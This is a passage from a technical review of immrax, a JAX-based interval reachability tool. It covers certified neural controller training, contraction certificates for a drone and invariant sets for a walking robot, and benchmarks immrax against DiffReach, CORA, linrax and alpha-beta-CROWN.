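| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 1,267 |

From the smallest platoon to the largest, the number of states grew sevenfold and the time per training step grew about 86-fold. That growth is steep, but much slower than that of a grid over the boundary, whose size grows exponentially with the number of states. The loss contained only the certificate, with no reward for fuel economy, comfort or speed. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a certifiable controller for 56 states, but it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by requiring certification.

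An obvious next step is to learn the polytope's shape. *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* suggests doing this by using immrax's gradients to choose H. Other reachability tools now support certified training too, including the one in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026).

### Certifying that a drone returns to its path

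An invariant set guarantees that a system stays within limits, but not that a drone follows its route. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train for *contraction*, which means any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. In the system dx/dt = −x, for example, the gap between two trajectories shrinks as e⁻ᵗ.

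In most systems the ordinary distance between trajectories can grow for a while before it shrinks. Contraction theory therefore uses a *metric*, a matrix M(x) that gives different weights to different directions and can vary with the state. One network learns the controller and another learns the metric. If J is the Jacobian of the closed loop and dM/dt is the rate at which M changes along the motion, the matrix

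S = MJ + JᵀM + dM/dt + 2cM

must have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region. The distance between trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), as long as they and the shortest path between them stay in the region.

Bounding S directly runs into the problem of lost dependencies, because M appears in it several times. The remedy is to write M in terms of a factor Θ, with M = ΘᵀΘ in the simplest case, and to bound a matrix G for which S = G + Gᵀ. In one dimension,

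G = Θ(dΘ/dt + Θ(J + c)).

This formula combines the terms in the bracket before multiplying by the outer Θ. In one dimension, S and 2G are equal, but interval arithmetic can bound them differently. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example with Θ between 0.5 and 1, dΘ/dt between −2 and −1.5, J between −1 and 1, and c = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on S gives [−5.75, 1.5], which fails the test, but on 2G it gives [−5, 0], which passes.

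For a drone with ten states, G has 100 entries, and immrax returns an interval for each. The largest possible eigenvalue of the symmetric part of G occurs when each entry is at one end of its interval, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to check, more than 10³⁰.

A theorem published by J. Rohn in 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The eigenvalue is the largest value of vᵀGv over vectors v of length one. This product multiplies each entry Gᵢⱼ by vᵢvⱼ, so the entry's worst value is the upper end of its interval if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign and the lower end if they have opposite signs. The worst-case matrix therefore depends only on the signs of v's ten components, which have 1,024 possible patterns. The reduction loses no accuracy, and a GPU can check all the patterns at once. But the number of patterns doubles with every added state and would pass a million at 20 states, so this method won't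 scale to systems about the size of the 56-state platoon.

The drone is a quadrotor whose state consists of three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. Training began with a region 1% of the intended size and enlarged it by one percentage point each time the loss reached zero. The program split each region into 100 pieces along the roll and pitch angles. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds of compilation. The final region included positions up to 10 units from the origin along each axis and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees.

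To follow a planned path x′(t) with planned control u′(t), the drone applies

u = π(x) − π(x′(t)) + u′(t),

where π is the trained network. This takes two evaluations of the network, whereas some earlier contraction methods had to search for a shortest path while the system was running.

The certificate does not show that the region is forward invariant. In a simulation with 100 random starting states, some trajectories left it. The controller brought them back, but the certificate did not guarantee that they would return. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave invariance and limits on the control inputs to future work.

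They do prove that tracking works if the drone starts close enough to a path that stays well inside the region. Their simplest test for "close enough" is very strict here. It requires a ball around the path to fit inside the region, so the 22.5-degree limit keeps the ball's radius below 0.39 radians. The bounds chosen for the metric then divide this radius by √50, so the guaranteed starting distance is less than 0.056, measured across all ten coordinates together. The region, by comparison, spans 20 units in each position coordinate. Using the metric itself would allow a less strict test, but computing it requires a difficult search for shortest paths.

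The polytope and contraction certificates each check an inequality that must hold at every state in a set. Neither integrates over time, so errors from Euler or Tsit5 steps can't affect them, but rounding errors can, because immrax doesn't bound them. On the hexagon's face x₁ = 1, the outward speed is exactly zero at one corner whatever the controller does, so there is no margin for rounding error. A user can guard against this by choosing a polytope whose conditions can hold with a clear margin and training until they do.

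### Enlarging the safe set of a walking robot

Walking again requires integration, because the analysis depends on the robot's state after a whole step. The two-legged walker in *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* has four state variables: the length and angle of the leg on the ground and their rates of change. When the other foot lands, the velocities jump and the legs swap roles.

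The calculation starts with an ellipsoid around the state just after a footfall in the normal gait. immrax moves the ellipsoid forward in time until all of it has passed through the surface of states where the foot touches the ground. Different starting states reach this surface at different times, so the program collects every intersection with it and bounds the states that result from the impact. Replacing the leg's angle with its tangent as a coordinate makes the surface flat, so each intersection is also an ellipsoid.

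The result is a number γ, the largest distance from the normal gait after the impact, on a scale where the starting ellipsoid has radius 1. If γ is at most 1, every state in the ellipsoid returns to it after one step and therefore after every later step.

immrax then differentiates γ with respect to the four feedback gains that control the force along the leg. The design procedure takes 20 gradient steps to reduce γ, enlarges the ellipsoid as far as the condition allows, and repeats until the enlargement falls below 1%. The final invariant set was 4.25 times larger than the one without this feedback.

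Computing the reachable sets took 19.56 seconds, including 4.55 seconds for compilation. Earlier methods took 17.7 minutes and about 36 hours on a different four-state walker, so the comparison is rough. In simulation, 100 trajectories from the edge of the starting ellipsoid stayed inside the set for 15 footfalls.

The ellipsoids come from Euler integration, so this certificate has the time-stepping error that the polytope and contraction certificates avoid. It also proves only that the robot stays near its normal gait, not that it returns to it. The feedback is linear, and nobody has yet used this procedure to train a neural network for walking.

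## How fast and how tight are its bounds, and how does it compare with other open tools?

immrax computes boxes very quickly, but for several systems plain boxes are too loose to prove anything. Much of the group's work since 2024 has given up some of that speed in exchange for tighter sets.

### Speed on the vehicle example

Harapanahalli and colleagues timed immrax on the vehicle with the neural network controller, using a desktop with a Ryzen 5 5600X processor and an Nvidia RTX 3070 graphics card. They cut the starting box into equal slices along all four coordinates and compared immrax with ReachMM, their earlier tool. The times are averages over ten runs, in seconds, and exclude compilation.

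| Boxes | ReachMM, Euler | immrax on CPU, Euler | immrax on GPU, Euler | immrax on GPU, Tsit5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0476 | 0.0112 | 0.0178 | 0.0983 |
| 16 | 0.690 | 0.143 | 0.0207 | 0.112 |
| 81 | 3.44 | 0.627 | 0.0306 | 0.187 |
| 256 | 11.0 | 1.44 | 0.0489 | 0.302 |
| 625 | 27.1 | 4.60 | 0.095 | 0.588 |
| 1,296 | 55.8 | 11.1 | 0.198 | 1.13 |

With a single box, the GPU is slower than the CPU because most of the GPU's cores are idle and each operation takes time to start. With 625 boxes, the GPU is 48 times faster than the CPU and 285 times faster than ReachMM. The GPU calculation takes only 11 times longer for 1,296 boxes than for one.

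Tsit5 takes about six times as long as Euler's method, but its column is the better guide to practical use because Euler steps can make a box too small. Even with Tsit5, the GPU bounds 1.5 seconds of driving from 625 boxes in 0.59 seconds, compared with 27.9 seconds on the CPU.

The benchmark is less informative about tightness. Harapanahalli and colleagues plot the sets but don't report their sizes. The extra boxes tighten the sets, but the vehicle clears the obstacle in every plot.

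Partitioning also takes much more computation as the number of states grows. Halving every side of the starting box produces 16 boxes for this vehicle, 4,096 for a drone with 12 states and about a million for a system with 20.

### A drone whose boxes become infinite

Keyi Shen and Glen Chou, who also work at Georgia Tech, published a much less favourable comparison in May 2026, in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. Their own tool, DiffReach, runs in JAX too, but it describes a set by a simple Taylor model,

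x = c + Az + r,

where z stands for the scaled starting state and time, and r is an unknown error inside a small box. The matrix A records how each coordinate depends on the starting state, so the set can tilt and stretch with the motion. The error box covers everything the linear part misses, including the integration error. An optional extra term captures some curvature. Ordinary Taylor models can have many more terms, but DiffReach limits them so that its arrays keep a fixed size, which suits compilation and the GPU.

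Shen and Chou ran both tools on the equations of a quadrotor with 12 states and no neural network, from 128 random starting boxes. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much looser, and up to 95% of its runs overflowed to infinite volume. The sets stayed loose after Shen and Chou split each starting box into 64. Their average volumes for immrax leave out the infinite runs, so the averages understate the gap.

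One possible cause is that the equations contain tan θ and 1/cos θ, where θ is the drone's pitch, and both are unbounded at 90 degrees. Once the box includes that angle, interval arithmetic returns an infinite rate of change, even if no real trajectory reaches it. Splitting into 64 boxes also helps only modestly with 12 states, since a grid of 64 can halve the range of at most six of them.

DiffReach has a milder form of the problem. In longer runs with a neural controller, 42% of its trajectories became unstable, some with infinite volumes. Splitting the starting set into eight parts along roll, pitch and yaw cut this to 24%.

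Shen and Chou don't report which inclusion function, solver or step size they used for immrax. They say it relies on "conservative interval propagation", which suggests they used plain boxes. If so, the test is good evidence that immrax's simplest mode fails on a common robot model that another tool can handle at similar speed. The mixed Jacobian-based form or a differently shaped set might have done better. The test also had no neural network controller, so it didn't exercise immrax's careful treatment of how a controller and a system interact.

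### Using relations between coordinates

One way to tighten loose boxes is to add redundant coordinates and apply interval refinement, as in the polytope training. The tightest version minimises and maximises every coordinate subject to all the known bounds. Each minimisation or maximisation is a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and the embedding system requires solving a new set of them for every face at every step.

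*Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling* replaces the linear programs with the simple arithmetic that tightened the hexagon's faces. Several redundant coordinates give several equations like y₃ = y₁ + y₂, and adding multiples of these equations produces new equations and new bounds. The method uses each equation alone and a fixed number of combinations of each pair. With this choice, adding a coordinate can never make the refinement of the existing ones looser.

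The first test used the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-state system whose trajectories settle into a repeating loop. With six redundant coordinates, the linear programs took 23.55 seconds. Subspace sampling took 0.027 seconds, but its final bound was 25% larger. Going from two redundant coordinates to six shrank the sampled bound from 29.4 to 1.66 and barely increased the running time.

A second test followed a platoon past an obstacle for three seconds, with small disturbances acting on every vehicle. It included CORA, an established MATLAB tool. The times are in seconds.

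| Vehicles | States | immrax, plain boxes | immrax, refined | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 3.11 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.015 | 1.97 | 5.56 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.025 | 10.3 | 10.57 |
| 12 | 48 | 0.029 | 35.0 | 12.85 |

Plain boxes were always the fastest but never proved the platoon safe, whereas the refined sets and CORA did. Refinement was about 100 times faster than CORA for three vehicles but nearly three times slower for twelve. Each vehicle adds two redundant coordinates, so the computation needed for a refinement grows with the fourth power of the platoon's length. The immrax runs used Euler steps, so their proofs are subject to an integration error that nobody has bounded.

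Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025) returned to exact refinement with *linrax*, a linear-program solver they wrote in JAX. JAX fixes the size of every array at compilation, so the solver can't delete redundant constraints as it finds them, as ordinary solvers do. Refining a face always produces such constraints, because the face's lower and upper bounds coincide in one direction. linrax keeps them and changes one rule of the simplex method, the standard procedure that moves from corner to corner of the allowed region, so that the method still works with them.

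On a short run of the oscillator, linrax took 2.1 seconds after 6.3 seconds of compilation. The solver in SciPy, a standard Python library, took 37.8 seconds, and the commercial solver Gurobi took 44.7 seconds. JAXopt, another JAX library, took 56.6 seconds and gave a bound 29% larger than linrax's. On a single small linear program, however, SciPy was about six times faster than linrax, so linrax's advantage comes from compiling the whole reachability calculation together rather than from a faster solver.

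An earlier version of linrax stopped before reaching the optimum on some problems, an error that Gould and colleagues have since corrected. Such an error can invalidate a reachability proof because the lower bound of a refined box is a minimum. If the solver stops above the true minimum, the bound is too high and the box can exclude reachable states.

### Letting the set change shape

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, tackled the wrapping effect by letting the orientation and proportions of the set change as it moves. They call the result a *parametope*. In its polytope form, it contains every state x for which

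α(x − c) ≤ y.

The centre c follows an ordinary trajectory, the matrix α sets the directions of the faces, and the vector y sets how far out they lie. The main theorem allows α to change in almost any smooth way, as long as each entry of y grows at least as fast as any state on the corresponding face could move outwards.

A good choice is dα/dt = −αJ, where J is the Jacobian at the centre. In a linear system without disturbances, this cancels all motion relative to the faces, so y stays constant. In the example of the point circling the origin, the square turns with the trajectories and keeps its size. In a nonlinear system, this cancels the motion to first order, so interval arithmetic has to bound only the remainder, which is small as long as the set is small.

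With this rule, immrax followed a mildly nonlinear Van der Pol oscillator around its loop in 0.0076 seconds, excluding compilation time, using 500 Tsit5 steps on a desktop computer. The polytope passed completely through the set it had started from, which Harapanahalli and Coogan take as verification that the loop is stable.

Ellipsoidal bounds took longer to compute. Bounding a 10-second motion of a robot arm with four states took 18.6 seconds, because the program had to solve an optimisation problem over matrices at every time step.

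*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* replaces that optimisation with a direct formula for how fast the set must grow. It starts from the same rule for α, then repeatedly adjusts how the set changes shape, using gradients to reduce the final volume. Every run that reaches the final time gives a valid set, so a user can stop whenever the result is tight enough.

For the robot arm, the starting ellipsoid had 39 times the volume of the largest one in an earlier study. In the first four iterations, the sets grew too large for the computation to reach the end of the 10-second period. The fifth reached it, and all 20 iterations took 7.5 seconds. A more strongly nonlinear oscillator took 1,500 iterations and 23.8 seconds, according to the main text, although a figure caption gives 3,000 iterations. The optimisation showed that letting the set grow more at the beginning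 could make it smaller at the end.

Both ellipsoid methods check every corner of an interval matrix of derivatives, and the number of corners doubles with each entry that varies. The robot arm has six such entries and so 64 corners. By the same count, Shen and Chou's quadrotor has about 16 even if the variables are in a favourable order, which gives 65,536 corners at every step. A GPU might handle that, but neither paper includes a test on a system of this size. The polytope version avoids checking corners, but its published test has only two states. It is therefore unclear whether changing shapes would let immrax handle the quadrotor.

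### Other open tools

Most alternatives to immrax use more flexible sets than boxes. CORA mainly uses *zonotopes*, which are images of higher-dimensional boxes under a linear map. In the plane, a zonotope can be a hexagon with parallel opposite sides. Star sets are more general because the box can also have corners cut off before it is mapped.

The table draws mainly on the surveys by Harapanahalli and colleagues (2024) and Shen and Chou (2026). A dash marks a point these surveys leave open for that tool. The GPU entry for POLAR-Express dates from 2024.

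| Tool | Sets | GPU | Gradients | Neural controllers | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | Boxes, polytopes, ellipsoids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bounds neither integration nor rounding error |
| DiffReach | Simple Taylor models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Encloses integration error |
| CORA | Zonotopes and others | – | – | Yes | Encloses linearisation error |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models and others | – | – | Yes | Encloses the Taylor remainder |
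| NNV | Star sets | – | – | Yes | – |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | No, CPU threads | – | Yes | Encloses the Taylor remainder |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | – | – | Yes | Encloses the Taylor remainder |
| GoTube | Tubes around a trajectory | Yes | Yes | Networks that define differential equations | Statistical guarantee only |
| jax_verify | Boxes and linear bounds | Yes | Yes | The network alone | Does not integrate over time |
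| alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds on boxes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not integrate over time |

Shen and Chou describe the established tools for neural-network-controlled systems as largely non-differentiable. Few tools therefore support training against a formal bound on a differential equation, and of these DiffReach is the closest to immrax. DiffReach is the better choice when tight sets and a bounded integration error matter most. It took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for a swarm of six with 72 states in total. The swarm's position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated trajectories.

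For conditions that don't involve following a system through time, alpha-beta-CROWN is the obvious competitor. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool proves a function F is positive on a box by finding a linear function below F and checking that this linear function's minimum on the box is positive. If the check fails, the tool splits the box and tries again.

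For F(x) = x² − x + 0.3 with x between 0 and 2, replacing x² with its tangent at x = 1 gives the lower bound x − 0.7. This is negative at x = 0, so the check fails. If the interval is split at x = 1, the tangents at 0.5 and 1.5 give lower bounds with a minimum of 0.05 on each half, which completes the proof. Plain interval arithmetic would need 41 equal slices.

alpha-beta-CROWN splits only the boxes that remain undecided, while immrax's vehicle notebook cuts the whole starting box into a uniform grid. A GPU can process tens of thousands of these boxes at once. Li and colleagues list stability, safety and contraction among the properties it can check, and its bounds are differentiable, so it could serve for much the same certificates as immrax's polytope and contraction training. It is less suited to bounding a continuous trajectory, because the user must first turn the differential equation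 into discrete steps.

In 2024, researchers had already used immrax's gradients to train certified controllers for a segway and a platoon of 28 vehicles. Shen and Chou group immrax with tools "primarily designed for offline verification", which is hard to accept as a description of its use in learning.

Their remark is fairer about use while a robot is moving. Gould and colleagues used immrax and linrax to adjust the vehicle's planned controls until its whole reachable set cleared the obstacle. Eight gradient steps took 195 seconds, after 52 seconds of compilation. This was slow partly because linrax supports only forward-mode differentiation, which becomes slow when one safety score depends on many control inputs. DiffReach ran inside a planner that updated about ten times a second while a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped block, although Shen and Chou describe that hardware test as qualitative.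 However, the planner with the detailed six-dimensional vehicle model was also built for online use, and it relies on immrax.

A fairer comparison could come from ARCH-COMP, a recurring contest in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. The 2024 report on its category for systems with neural network controllers has 15 authors, including developers of CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and CROWN-Reach, but none of the three who created immrax. Developers who take part usually co-author the report, so immrax probably didn't compete that year. It is unclear whether it has entered since.

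It is also unclear how many people outside Coogan's group use immrax. Shen and Chou have used it, but only as a baseline for their own tool.
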